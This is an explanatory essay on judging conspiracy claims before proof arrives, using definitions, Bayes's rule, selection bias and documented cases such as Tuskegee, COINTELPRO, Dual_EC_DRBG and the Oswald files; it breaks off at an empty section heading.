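# How to tell a conspiracy theory from a confirmed fact: timing, official denials and base rates

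## What counts as a conspiracy theory, what counts as confirmed, and why timing matters

A conspiracy is a secret plan by two or more people to do something harmful, unlawful or deceptive. A conspiracy theory, in the neutral sense, is a claim that a conspiracy explains some event, for example that a security service arranged a fatal car crash or that rival companies secretly agreed on prices. Some of these claims later prove true, as the suspicions about the Watergate burglary did. Many prove false, and some stay unresolved for decades. Proof tends to come late, if at all, so people who see such a claim in the news have to judge it on incomplete evidence. A reasonable person should decide what to believe in the meantime by weighing evidence and probability, which requires separating several things that everyday talk of conspiracy theories lumps together.

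### Rival definitions

*Understanding Conspiracy Theories* (Douglas, Uscinski and colleagues, 2019), a review of research from psychology, political science and neighbouring fields, observes that many arguments about conspiracy theories start as disputes over what counts as one. It neutrally defines a conspiracy theory as an allegation, which "may or may not be true", of a secret plot by two or more powerful actors. The definition excludes ordinary crime, such as a plan to rob a corner shop.

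In *Conspiracy Theories and the Conventional Wisdom Revisited*, the philosopher Charles Pigden defines a conspiracy theory more broadly, as any theory that posits a secret plan by some group to influence events by partly secret means. The plan need not succeed or stay secret. Brutus and Cassius plotted against Caesar in private and boasted of the murder in public, and the theory that they had conspired was still a conspiracy theory once all Rome knew it to be true. A theory can also be proven beyond doubt, since Pigden uses the word for any organised set of propositions meant to explain some alleged facts. His definition therefore includes theories that nobody calls conspiracy theories in conversation, such as the standard account of the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which members of al-Qaeda secretly planned to hijack four aircraft.

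Other writers make falsehood part of the definition. In *Classifying Conspiratorial Narratives At Scale*, Diab, Nefriana and Lin (2024) needed a definition to sort Reddit posts by computer, and they found two kinds in the research literature. One kind lists ingredients, typically some actors, a secret agreement and a hidden, malevolent goal. The other depends on whether the theory is true. Their example of the second kind, from the psychologists Viren Swami and Adrian Furnham, begins "a set of false beliefs" and goes on to describe an all-powerful group pursuing evil ends. Diab and colleagues note that this wording excludes Watergate, because that conspiracy was real.

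If conspiracy theories are false by definition, then "no conspiracy theory has ever turned out to be true" is correct in the same way as "no bachelor is married." We can't learn from it how often officials or companies plot in secret, because any claim that is proven stops counting as a conspiracy theory. The label is also useless as a reason for doubt, because nobody can know that a claim deserves it without first finding out that the claim is false. Diab and colleagues conclude that truth should stay out of the definition, and they define a conspiracy theory by the accusation it makes.

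A milder pejorative definition is harder to dismiss. The journalist David Aaronovitch describes conspiracy thinking as the unnecessary assumption of conspiracy "where other explanations are more probable". Rudy Reichstadt, who founded Conspiracy Watch, a French organisation that monitors such theories, quotes this with approval in *JD Vance's Laughter, or the Triumph of Conspiracist Thinking* (2025). He points out that the definition leaves room for reasonable suspicion, because minutes after the first plane hit the World Trade Center, a terrorist attack, and so a conspiracy, was already the most plausible explanation. Swami and Furnham make falsehood part of the meaning, but Aaronovitch requires only poor support, so a conspiracy theory in his sense can turn out to be true. However, people usually disagree about whether the other explanations really are more probable, so calling a claim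 a conspiracy theory in this sense is a judgement that needs separate evidence.

People slide from one meaning to another. A politician may call an accusation a conspiracy theory, which is accurate in the neutral sense because it alleges a secret plan, but the audience hears the pejorative sense, that it is false or silly. Douglas and colleagues warn that the term can neutralise valid concerns in this way. Pigden's example is Tony Blair, who in 2005 dismissed a report as a conspiracy theory, though according to Pigden a leaked memo bore it out. Pigden thinks a general policy of disbelieving conspiracy theories can be defended, if at all, only with a "slanted definition" of the term. Philosophers still argue over whether such theories deserve suspicion as a class (generalism) or only one by one, on their own evidence (particularism), but that debate makes sense only if the term is used neutrally.

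### True, justified, confirmed

Suppose that in March a town council gives a road contract to a local firm. Joan immediately says that the firm bribed the mayor. She has said the same about every contract for twenty years. Her neighbour Martin reads the published tender file and doubts her, because the firm made the lowest of five bids and the auditor found nothing odd. In September a bookkeeper gives the firm's bank records to a newspaper, which prints them. The following spring the mayor pleads guilty.

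Joan was right in March but had no good reason for her belief, while Martin's doubt was reasonable given what he could see, though he was wrong. A third neighbour, who noticed in June that the mayor had just paid off a large mortgage in cash, had fair grounds for suspicion three months before the public had any proof.

Whether the bribe took place depends on what the mayor and the firm did, so the answer doesn't change over time. Whether somebody is justified in believing in the bribe depends on their evidence, which can differ between neighbours and change from month to month. Confirmation is a public event that happens when documents, a court finding, an official admission or other evidence that outsiders can check establishes the conspiracy. According to Douglas and colleagues, a plot usually fails or otherwise comes to light first, and the appropriate experts then judge that it really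 occurred. Confirmation is strong evidence of truth, but it can be wrong, since courts sometimes convict innocent people. It also covers only what the evidence establishes. The mayor's guilty plea settles the accusation about one road contract but doesn't confirm Joan's other accusations.

A Columbia Journalism Review article on press coverage of the theory that the Covid-19 virus leaked from a laboratory makes a similar distinction. It argues that a theory with disreputable origins can be fundamentally true, and a scientifically grounded one can be false. Many journalists wrongly treated the character of the theory as if it settled the facts. The article adds that it still matters who puts a theory forward and on what basis. This is fair, because a source's record is evidence, though weaker than a bank statement.

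Pigden argues that people cannot always choose what to believe but can often choose how they form beliefs, and that praise or blame belongs primarily to these strategies. This helps explain what was wrong with Joan, whose strategy is to allege a bribe every time. She will never miss a real one, but she will also condemn every honest mayor the town elects. Someone who believed in no bribe until a court had found one would avoid that mistake, but would miss dishonest mayors for as long as they stayed out of court. Pigden recommends a middle course, which is to investigate and to believe in a conspiracy if the evidence supports it. He allows that such a belief can be rational even without proof beyond reasonable doubt.

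### The timing problem

From March to September, nothing on the public record separated Joan's true accusation from a false one. This is an example of the timing problem, in which a true claim can lack decisive evidence for years and may look just like a false one until then. How long this lasts depends on the exposure lag, the time from the start of a conspiracy to the first public evidence strong enough to establish it. In the invented town, the lag was about six months.

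The Open University's *How to spot a conspiracy theory when you see one*, an article by a long-standing researcher of the subject, rejects the idea of calling every claim "unproven" because any of them might be proved some day. It considers this a way of dodging the problem. That seems right, because "it might be proved later" applies equally to a claim that a mayor took bribes and a claim that a royal family are lizards, so it cannot help anyone choose between them. The article argues instead that real conspiracies differ fundamentally from the far-fetched claims of conspiracy theorists. That may well be so, but any list of the differences has to be based on the real conspiracies that came to light, and these may not resemble the ones that did not.

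Six months is also the figure in a popular joke. On 16 December 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, told an audience in Pennsylvania that a conspiracy theory is "something that was true six months before the media admitted it". He was replying to a magazine profile in which the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had called him a conspiracy theorist. Two weeks later, Reichstadt called the idea a tired argument. *At this point, conspiracy theories might as well be called spoiler alerts*, by the phrase-collector Barry Popik, records a similar joke from the pandemic. A Twitter user proposed on 3 June 2021 that conspiracy theories be called spoiler alerts, and another user's version of 16 July became popular.

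Fox News (2025) printed Vance's remark with its opening qualifier, "at least on some of these conspiracy theories", which limits it to a handful of claims that Vance had picked. Salon (2025) left the qualifier out, turning the remark into a false general rule.

The joke is right that a claim's truth does not depend on when newspapers accept it, and that a dismissive label in January is weak evidence about what documents will show in July. But the joke's number has no data behind it. The joke also treats acceptance by the media as confirmation, although newspapers can accept a claim that nobody has established, or ignore one that a court has. And it treats being right early as the same thing as having been reasonable. Reichstadt replies that a stopped clock shows the correct time twice a day but is no use for telling the time. Whether a person was reasonable depends on the grounds they had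 at the time, so his reply works against Joan but not against the neighbour who had noticed the mortgage.

Vance's own examples fit the joke badly. One was his view that masking three-year-olds was stupid, which, as Reichstadt says, is an opinion about policy and alleges no secret plan. Another was that the media and the government had covered up Joe Biden's inability to do the job. That claim alleges concealment, so it is a conspiracy theory in the neutral sense. Reichstadt replies that the media had widely covered worries about Biden's health before the 2020 election, which addresses the charge against the media but not the one against the government. The last was that Biden was trying to jail political opponents, which Reichstadt says the facts have never supported.

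### Weighing evidence before the proof arrives

Probability theory has a standard rule for changing one's mind by the right amount as evidence comes in. It is called Bayes's rule, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20 per cent is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

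The prior odds are the odds before counting the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false.

A jar holds 49 ordinary coins and one trick coin with heads on both sides. Somebody draws a coin at random and tosses it five times, and it lands heads every time. The prior odds that it is the trick coin are 1 to 49. Five heads in a row are certain with the trick coin and have a probability of 1 in 32 with an ordinary one, so the likelihood ratio is 32. The posterior odds are therefore 32 to 49, a probability of about 40 per cent. The evidence is strong, but the coin is still more likely to be ordinary because trick coins are so rare in the jar. A single tail would prove that the coin is ordinary, while a sixth head would double the odds that it is the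 trick coin to 64 to 49, or about 57 per cent.

The prior is harder to set for a real accusation than for a coin drawn from a jar, where anyone can count the coins. For an accusation against a company or a ministry, the prior has to start from a base rate, meaning how often that sort of wrongdoing happens in some defined group (the reference class), and people can reasonably disagree about which group to use. Multiplying also works this simply only when each piece of evidence is independent of the others. Five articles that repeat one anonymous source are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

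The rule implies that how much a lack of proof counts against a claim depends on how fast conspiracies of that kind usually come to light. Let *F* be the probability that a true conspiracy of a certain kind would have come to light by now, and assume that a false claim never produces genuine proof. The likelihood ratio for "no proof so far" is then 1 − *F*. If only one such conspiracy in twenty comes to light within a year, *F* after a year is 0.05 and the ratio is 0.95, so a year without proof should barely change the odds that the claim is true. Once *F* reaches 0.9, the lack of proof cuts those odds to a tenth of their starting value.

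### Selection bias

Finding *F* is the hard part, because we can measure how long a conspiracy lasted only if it has come to light. Estimates based on known conspiracies will therefore be too short. The same would happen if we asked people how long their lost keys were missing and heard only from those who found them. This error, drawing conclusions only from the cases that came to light, is called selection bias.

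Douglas and colleagues write that conspiracies "tend to fail" because plans are hard to carry out and people are hard to keep quiet. As a summary of the known cases, this is open to selection bias, since a plot that succeeded and stayed hidden would not be among them. The reason they give is less vulnerable to that objection, because researchers do not need a complete list of plots to study how hard it is to keep people quiet. Selection bias is not evidence that many conspiracies remain hidden, either. The known cases alone cannot show whether the number is large or small.

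The same error makes people who believe in conspiracy theories look more accurate than they are. After the mayor's guilty plea, the town will remember that Joan was right about the contract, but few will recall the other contracts she called corrupt over twenty years. A list of conspiracy theories that came true likewise leaves out every theory that people held just as firmly and later forgot. To learn what share of conspiracy theories come true, somebody would have to write down all the ones in circulation on a given day, before anyone knew how they would turn out, and follow every one for years.

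## What documented cases show about the path from allegation to proof

Nobody has tracked a full list of conspiracy theories to see how each turned out, so most of the evidence about how suspicion turns into proof comes from individual cases. These can answer narrower questions, such as who suspected what before there was proof and what kind of evidence settled the matter. Five dates matter in each case: when the conspiracy began, when somebody first alleged it in public, when officials responded, when decisive evidence first became public, and when officials acknowledged the truth. In several cases, one or more of these events never happened.

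### Tuskegee and MKUltra: no theory before the exposure

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began observing about 600 Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, roughly 400 of whom had syphilis, to see how the disease progresses without treatment. Its doctors told the men they were being treated for "bad blood" and withheld penicillin even after it became the standard cure in the 1940s.

The Tuskegee syphilis study was only partly secret. From 1936 its doctors published results in medical journals, under titles that included the words "untreated syphilis". Anyone with access to a medical library could learn that the men were going untreated, though not what the doctors were telling them. Irwin Schatz, a cardiologist in Detroit, read one of the papers and wrote to protest in 1965, but got no reply. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the Public Health Service in San Francisco, objected internally in 1966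 and again in 1968, but in 1969 a panel of doctors decided to continue the study. Buxtun eventually gave documents to the Associated Press, whose reporter Jean Heller published the story on 25 July 1972. Officials did not dispute the facts. They ended the study that autumn, and President Clinton apologised for it in 1997.

No public theory came before Heller's article. In 1970, hardly anyone outside medicine had heard of the study, so people who dismissed conspiracy theories had no theory about it to dismiss. A false theory that the government had infected the men with syphilis appeared afterwards. The documents never supported this, and the doctors had picked men who already had the disease.

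In April 1953, Allen Dulles, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), approved MKUltra, a programme of research into controlling human behaviour. Its researchers gave LSD and other drugs to people, some of whom did not know they were in an experiment. Frank Olson, an army scientist, fell to his death from a New York hotel window that November, nine days after a CIA officer secretly put LSD in his drink.

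The public learned of this by accident. In December 1974 *The New York Times* reported on a different CIA operation, which had spied on Americans at home, and President Ford appointed a commission to investigate it. The commission's report of June 1975 disclosed the LSD tests and the death of a man it did not name. The allegation, the proof and the official acknowledgement therefore became public at the same time, 22 years after the programme began.

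The proof was also thin, because Richard Helms, as director of the CIA, had ordered the programme's files destroyed in 1973. Seven boxes of financial records survived because they were stored in a different archive. CIA staff found them in 1977 while answering a Freedom of Information Act request from the writer John Marks. Much of what historians know about the scale of MKUltra comes from those boxes, and without them the programme might look today like a couple of isolated scandals.

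### COINTELPRO and NSA surveillance: right in general, vague in detail

COINTELPRO was a campaign that the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) began in August 1956 against the American Communist Party. The FBI later extended it to Black nationalists, the Ku Klux Klan and opponents of the Vietnam War, among others. Agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages, tried to get people sacked and set rival groups against each other.

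During the 1960s many activists said that the FBI was spying on them and planting informers. They were right, but they had no name for the programme and little idea of how it worked. On 8 March 1971 burglars broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and posted the stolen files to newspapers and politicians. The attorney general, John Mitchell, urged editors not to publish, but *The Washington Post* did on 24 March. One sheet carried the unexplained word "COINTELPRO". The television reporter Carl Stern went to court to find out what it meant, and obtained the documents that explained it in December 1973. The Justice Department published its own account in November 1974, and in 1976 a Senate inquiry, the Church Committee, counted 2,370 separate COINTELPRO actions.

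Another of the stolen memos recommended more interviews with dissidents, partly to persuade them that "there is an FBI agent behind every mailbox". This makes it harder to judge how reasonable the activists were. The FBI wanted people to feel watched whether or not an agent was watching them, so that feeling was poor evidence that an activist's own group was being watched. A leaked plan or a member with an invented past would have been much better evidence.

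Public allegations about surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, were more specific before proof emerged. In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the agency to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk and to intercept some international calls without warrants. *The New York Times* reported the interceptions in December 2005, and Bush confirmed them the next day. *USA Today* reported the collection of telephone records in May 2006, relying on unnamed sources, and officials did not confirm it.

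People who believed the report had fair grounds, since several insiders had talked to a national newspaper, but they could not prove it. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the foreign surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it had only a speculative fear that the government was intercepting their communications. On 5 June *The Guardian* published a secret court order, leaked by the contractor Edward Snowden, that required the telephone company Verizon to hand over records of its customers' calls. The next day *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* revealed PRISM, through which the NSA had obtained emails and other data from companies such as Microsoft and Google since 2007. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, acknowledged both programmes within days.

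The NSA's telephone programme is the clearer example of a confirmed conspiracy, since a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law had never authorised it. PRISM, by contrast, rested on a statute that Congress had debated in public, and a federal oversight board found in 2014 that the core of the programme was lawful. The government kept its scale and the names of the companies secret. Many people believed before June 2013 that the NSA read foreigners' email with the help of American firms, but the public learned of PRISM itself from the leak.

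### Dual_EC_DRBG: a specific suspicion, six years early

Encryption software makes its secret keys from random numbers, so an eavesdropper who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. Dual_EC_DRBG was one of four random number generators in a standard that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in June 2006. It uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them. Multiplying a point by a whole number means adding it to itself that many times. This is quick to do, but nobody knows a practical way to recover a large number from the result.

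The standard fixes two points on the curve, *P* and *Q*. At each step the generator holds a secret number *r*. It calculates *rQ* and releases most of one coordinate as its random output. It also calculates *rP*, from which it gets the secret for the next step. This is safe as long as nobody knows how *P* and *Q* are related. But suppose that whoever chose the points started with *P*, picked a number *k* and set *Q* = *kP*. Then *rQ* is the same as *k* times *rP*, and so

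*rP* = *k*⁻¹(*rQ*)

where *k*⁻¹ is the number that undoes multiplication by *k*. A person who knows *k* can reconstruct *rQ* from the output, with some guessing for the missing digits, and so calculate *rP*. That gives the generator's next secret and every number that follows.

In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out at Crypto, a leading cryptography conference. They showed that whoever picked the points could have kept such a *k*, but they could not show that anyone had. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015) describes several other odd features of the generator. The standard did not explain where *P* and *Q* came from. It let users generate their own points, but a product could be officially validated only if it used the NSA's. The generator was also about a thousand times slower than the alternatives in the same standard.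 It was therefore a puzzling choice for the NSA to promote, and also for hiding a back door, because it seemed that almost nobody would use it.

On 5 September 2013 *The New York Times* reported that documents from Snowden showed the NSA had put a back door in the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. On 20 December Reuters reported that the security company RSA had secretly received ten million dollars from the NSA to make the generator the default in one of its products. Koblitz and Menezes note that RSA never denied taking the money, though it said it would never take a bribe to weaken its customers' protection.

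NIST denied that it would deliberately weaken a standard, and it withdrew the generator in 2014. In 2015 the NSA's director of research called it regrettable that the agency had kept supporting the generator after 2007, but he did not admit that anyone had planted a back door. The case counts as confirmed because of leaked documents, a payment and a design that made the back door possible, although nobody has confessed and nobody outside the agency has published the number *k*.

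### The elliptic-curve seeds: the same agency, and a suspicion that failed

The NSA also supplied the standard elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000, which now protect much of the web's traffic. The committee that first asked for curves, in the 1990s, feared that some might have undiscovered weaknesses and wanted them picked at random. According to Koblitz and Menezes, the NSA took an arbitrary number, the seed, and passed it through SHA-1, a function that scrambles its input and is practically impossible to reverse. The result determined the curve. Anyone could check that a curve came from its seed, but not where the seed had come from.

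In 1999 the cryptographer Michael Scott pointed out that an agency that secretly knew how to break one elliptic curve in a million could keep trying seeds until it generated such a curve. The idea became popular after the Snowden leaks. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, says the idea was "not without reason", given what the NSA had done with Dual_EC_DRBG.

Koblitz and Menezes tested the idea with arithmetic. There are about 2²⁵⁷ curves of the relevant kind for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, and roughly one in 2⁸ passes the known safety checks. If the NSA could break one in 2⁴⁰ of those, it would have to try about 2⁴⁸ seeds to find a weak curve. But there would be around 2²⁰⁹ weak curves, and outside researchers would have had to overlook that entire family since 1997. In 2017 the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described a more efficient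 search, which needed a family of only 2⁶¹ weak curves. Koblitz and Menezes accepted that they had overstated the difficulty, but still estimated that the search would take at least 2⁸⁶ basic operations, almost certainly too many for the NSA in 1997.

In October 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, using its model Claude, found that the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator that the NSA had started with the time on a computer's clock. Valsorda rewrote the procedure himself to check it, as he describes in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). The seed for P-256 comes from a clock reading of 16 August 1997, on the 1,842nd attempt.

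Coincidence can be ruled out. A seed is 160 bits long, so there are 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds. Two years contain about 2²⁶ possible starting times, one per second, and none of the published seeds that Valsorda lists took more than 7,026 attempts, or about 2¹³. These starting times and attempts can produce only about 2³⁹ seeds, so an unrelated seed has about a 1 in 2¹²¹ chance of matching one of them.

The result also shows that the NSA had little room to cheat. Valsorda supposes that it could have lied about the time and picked any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable curves after it. That would give it about 2³⁰ choices, while Bernstein and Lange's search needed about 2⁷⁰. With only 2³⁰ choices, the simpler method of trying seeds until one produced a weak curve would require about 2²¹⁹ secretly weak curves, an even larger family than the one Koblitz and Menezes found implausible.

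The best innocent explanation before 2026 was also wrong. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the story was that an NSA mathematician, Jerry Solinas, had made the seeds from a joke sentence such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". If someone had disproved this in 2020, the NSA would have appeared to be caught in a lie, when people had simply misremembered. There is still a gap in the explanation, because the procedure produces about twice as many acceptable seeds as the NSA published, and Valsorda found no good reason for the missing half. Solved mysteries often leave some details unexplained, so an unexplained detail is weak evidence of a plot.

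### What a cryptographer could have believed in 2010

In 2010 both suspicions involved the NSA, unexplained numbers and an official standard. A cryptographer who looked only at those features would have had to treat them alike, but the technical details justified different conclusions.

The cryptographer would have known exactly how a back door in Dual_EC_DRBG could work. Anyone who had secretly chosen *k* could use it, while everyone else would find the generator as hard to predict as one without a back door. A spy agency would want this because it could read other people's messages without letting foreign spies read its own side's. The design was also slow, and its only obvious advantage was a mathematical proof of security, which assumed that *P* and *Q* were unrelated. A reasonable cryptographer could have thought a deliberate back door quite likely without being sure. Even a cryptographer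 who doubted it could have avoided the generator, because the same standard offered three faster ones.

The curves were different because nobody knew of any weakness to exploit. If the NSA had found one, it would have been betting that no mathematician in Russia or China would find it too, while the US government itself relied on the curves. Since 2005 the agency had approved P-256 for material classified Secret and P-384 for Top Secret. Koblitz, Koblitz and Menezes (2008) record that in 2005 it was also urging industry to move to elliptic curves, which it might have done either because it trusted the curves or because it wanted others to use weak ones. A reasonable cryptographer in 2010 could have wished for better-documented seeds and still thought a back door in the curves very unlikely.

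Some good arguments for the curves came later. Koblitz and Menezes point out that the published Snowden documents contain no sign that the NSA was ahead of outside researchers in breaking elliptic curves. They also note that the agency's defensive branch made the curves in the 1990s, whereas nearly all the misconduct Snowden revealed came after 2001, when power had shifted to the branch that spies on others. Nobody outside the agency could have used the Snowden files in 2010, so these arguments don't affect what was reasonable to believe then.

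The NSA's earlier record was mixed. In the early 1990s, supporters of a rival system claimed that the agency had put a back door in its Digital Signature Algorithm. According to Koblitz and Menezes, those supporters offered no evidence, and nobody has since found a way to build such a back door. In 1995 the agency changed a standard scrambling function, the forerunner of SHA-1, without giving a reason. About a decade later, outside researchers broke the original version by a method that the changed version resisted, so the change had probably made the standard safer.

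### The Oswald files: a proved cover-up and an unproved murder plot

President John F. Kennedy was shot dead in Dallas on 22 November 1963. Police arrested Lee Harvey Oswald, a former Marine who had lived in the Soviet Union, and two days later the nightclub owner Jack Ruby killed him. The Warren Commission, the official inquiry, concluded in 1964 that Oswald had fired the shots and found no evidence of a conspiracy. People have since confused two claims about the CIA. Documents have proved that the agency hid what it knew about Oswald, but not that its officers were involved in the murder.

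On 30 November 2026 a task force of the US House of Representatives published a report on the files released since 2025. *Read the new JFK assassination report in full* (Mollman, 2026) summarises its findings about Oswald. In the four years before the assassination, the CIA collected at least 180 pages on him, and more than 20 of its staff drafted or signed reports about him. Yet Richard Helms, who later ordered the MKUltra files destroyed, told the Warren Commission in 1964 that the agency's information was "probably minimal". James Angleton, the head of counterintelligence, oversaw a programme that intercepted Oswald's letters, but he later denied under oath that Oswald had been the subject of any CIA project.

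George Joannides, the third officer whom the task force accuses of misleading investigators, oversaw a group of Cuban exiles that publicised Oswald's support for Castro. In 1978 the CIA made him its contact with a House committee investigating the assassination, and he did not mention his earlier role. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported in July that newly released documents confirmed he had helped fund and oversee the group. Axios' *Secret CIA report boasted about tricking Congress in JFK probe, whistleblower says* (2025) describes an August 1978 memo in which a CIA official bragged about misleading the committee's chief counsel. This account is weaker evidence than the released files because it rests on the word of a historian who says he came across the memo by accident.

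The concealment came out in stages. Critics of the Warren Commission were complaining about it in the 1960s, and the CIA responded in 1967 with Dispatch 1035-960, which told its stations how to counter them. In 1976 the Church Committee documented that the FBI and the CIA had withheld information from the commission. According to the House Oversight Committee, Dan Hardway, who had worked for the 1978 inquiry, told the task force that the CIA's historian had admitted this about ten years earlier. The critics were therefore right, decades before the full files appeared, that the commission had lacked important information.

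In *Statement for the Record*, the journalist Morley (2025) went much further, telling the task force that CIA officers were complicit in Kennedy's death. But as Mollman writes, the report's findings do not establish that the CIA took part in the assassination or knew of a plot beforehand.

Proof of the cover-up makes a murder plot only slightly more likely than if the CIA had opened its files at once. An agency that had helped to kill the president would certainly hide its files on the killer. So would an agency that had illegally opened mail, plotted to kill Castro, and failed to warn anyone about a man who then shot the president. The Church Committee established that the CIA did open mail and plot against Castro, so it had reasons to hide its files even if it played no part in the assassination.

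Readers could make the same leap with two other documents in the report. Ruby wrote from jail that Lyndon Johnson, who succeeded Kennedy, had known about the killing in advance. A handwriting expert concluded that Ruby wrote the letter, but that does not show that he was right or in a position to know. A Soviet memo of December 1963 records that Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, privately suspected a wide political conspiracy. He was attorney general, so his opinion deserves some weight, but the memo does not contain the evidence he based it on.

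An official finding of conspiracy can rest on evidence that is later rejected. In 1979 the House committee that Joannides had misled concluded that Kennedy was probably killed as a result of a conspiracy. It relied heavily on a police sound recording that seemed to contain a shot from a second gunman. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel rejected the analysis, finding that the sounds came about a minute after the shooting.

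The National Archives still cannot find over 300,000 working folders from an earlier review, and the House Oversight Committee's *Task Force on the Declassification of Federal Secrets Releases Report* acknowledges that nobody can yet certify full disclosure. These gaps are a good reason to keep looking, but they are not evidence of what the missing folders contain.

### COVID-19: a change of standing without confirmation

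The conspiracy theory about the origin of COVID-19 is that people knew the virus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan and hid the fact. A laboratory accident alone would not be a conspiracy, because nobody plans one. In early 2020 public debate confused the cover-up theory with the much less plausible claim that China had built the virus as a weapon. In February a group of scientists condemned "conspiracy theories" about an unnatural origin in a letter to *The Lancet*, and in March a widely cited paper in *Nature Medicine* dismissed every laboratory scenario as implausible.

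By the middle of 2021 the hypothesis that the COVID-19 virus came from a laboratory had become respectable. That May, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that it remained viable and deserved a proper investigation. President Biden ordered the intelligence agencies to review the question, and Facebook stopped removing posts claiming that the virus was man-made. No decisive evidence had appeared. Nobody had produced a laboratory sample of the virus that predated the outbreak, or an infected animal from the Wuhan market where many early cases clustered. The main change was that more experts admitted how little anyone knew, partly because China had restricted what outside investigators could see.

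The evidence since then has been mixed. Studies published in 2022 found that the earliest known patients lived close to the market, and that samples from the area where traders sold live animals tested positive more often. But a leaked 2018 research proposal, which the funder had rejected, showed that scientists, including some in Wuhan, had wanted to modify related viruses in a way that some people find suspicious. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, but with low confidence. In June 2025 a World Health Organization advisory group concluded that the available evidence favoured spread from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory origin without records that China had not shared.

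In April 2025 the White House put up a web page that presented a laboratory leak as the true origin of COVID-19. The page was an official statement, but it differs from Clapper's admission about PRISM because he was speaking for the government that ran the programme and held its records. The White House was accusing someone else, and its page contained no decisive new evidence.

Someone who in March 2020 put the chance that a laboratory accident caused the Covid-19 pandemic at 25 per cent had little reason to change that estimate much in May 2021, when the hypothesis became respectable. People who had been certain either way had the most to correct.

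### How long proof took

The table gives the five dates and the exposure lag for each case.

| Case | Start | First public allegation | Official response | First decisive evidence | Official acknowledgement | Exposure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuskegee | 1932 | July 1972 | July 1972, facts not disputed | July 1972 | July 1972 | 40 years |
| MKUltra | April 1953 | June 1975 | January 1975, inquiry into other CIA activities | June 1975 | June 1975 | 22 years |
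| COINTELPRO | August 1956 | 1960s, in general terms | March 1971, request not to publish | March 1971 | November 1974 | Nearly 15 years |
| NSA telephone records | October 2001 | May 2006 | May 2006, no confirmation | June 2013 | June 2013 | Nearly 12 years |
| PRISM | 2007 | June 2013 | June 2013 | June 2013 | June 2013 | About 6 years |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | By June 2006 | August 2007 | September 2013, denial by NIST | September 2013 | None of a deliberate back door | At least 7 years |
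| CIA concealment about Oswald | 1964 | 1960s | 1967, dispatch on countering critics | 1976 | About 2015 | 12 years |
| CIA part in Kennedy's murder | Not established | 1960s | Denial | None | None | None |
| Back door in the NIST curves | Seeds made in 1997–98 | 1999 | None specific | October 2026, against the claim | None | None |
| Laboratory origin of COVID-19 | Late 2019, if true | Early 2020 | Early 2020, denial by the Wuhan laboratory | None | None from China | None |

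The shortest lag is about six years, far longer than the six months in JD Vance's joke. But the lags depend on which evidence counts as decisive. The medical papers had shown by 1936 that doctors were leaving the Tuskegee men untreated, and treating those papers as decisive would cut that lag from 40 years to four. The stolen FBI files proved in 1971 that the bureau was trying to intimidate dissidents, but the documents that explained COINTELPRO came out almost three years later. Disproof can be slow too. The suspicion about the curves lasted 27 years, from Scott's remark to the discovery that cleared them.

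Public suspicion did little to produce the proof. Heller learned about Tuskegee from an insider, and MKUltra surfaced in an inquiry into something else. The activists' complaints about the FBI may have inspired the burglars, but the proof came from the files. Even the accurate warning about Dual_EC_DRBG did not lead to its own confirmation, since Snowden was leaking material about surveillance in general. But the warning did help reporters and cryptographers who knew about it recognise what the documents meant.

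### What cases chosen for their outcome cannot show

A list of confirmed conspiracies includes only cases that turned out to be real, so it can't be used to estimate how often such things happen. It can only show that they are possible. Tuskegee, for example, proved that a US government agency could mistreat hundreds of people for 40 years without a public scandal.

Confirmed cases alone cannot show which features distinguish true claims from false ones. All the confirmed cases here involve a secretive government body with a motive, but so do the suspicion about the curves and the theory that the CIA killed Kennedy. To tell whether a feature is informative, researchers need to know how common it is among both true and false claims. The comparison between Dual_EC_DRBG and the curves is only one pair, but it is more useful than another confirmed case would be because the agency and subject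 are roughly the same while the outcomes differ.

The list is also entirely American. The United States has an unusually strong freedom of information law, and in these cases Congress, the courts and the press could all force the release of documents. A country with none of these might have more conspiracies but confirm fewer of them.

The lags are also biased, because the table includes only conspiracies that have already been exposed. A programme that began in 2007 can have a recorded lag of at most 19 years by the end of 2026, so one with a 40-year lag, like Tuskegee's, could not appear in the table until 2047. Recent cases may have come to light faster than old ones, because one person can now copy thousands of files. But the table would show shorter lags for recent cases even if nothing had changed, since any recent conspiracies with long lags would still be secret. The same bias affects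 any model fitted to known exposures, including the physicist David Robert Grimes's formula for how long secrets last, which draws on both Tuskegee and PRISM.

Several of these exposures also depended on luck. A better lock might have stopped the burglars in Media, and Koblitz and Menezes think that without Snowden the world would probably never have learned that the NSA held the key to Dual_EC_DRBG. This is some reason to think that other similar conspiracies have stayed hidden, but it doesn't show that any particular accusation is true.

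## Should conspiracy theories be distrusted as a class?

Generalists think we have good reason to doubt a claim simply because it alleges a conspiracy, at least if it is the kind of claim people usually call a conspiracy theory. Particularists disagree. If the generalists are right, their rule would save a lot of work, because proof can take decades to appear and people make far more accusations than anyone could investigate.

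### Popper and the "conspiracy theory of society"

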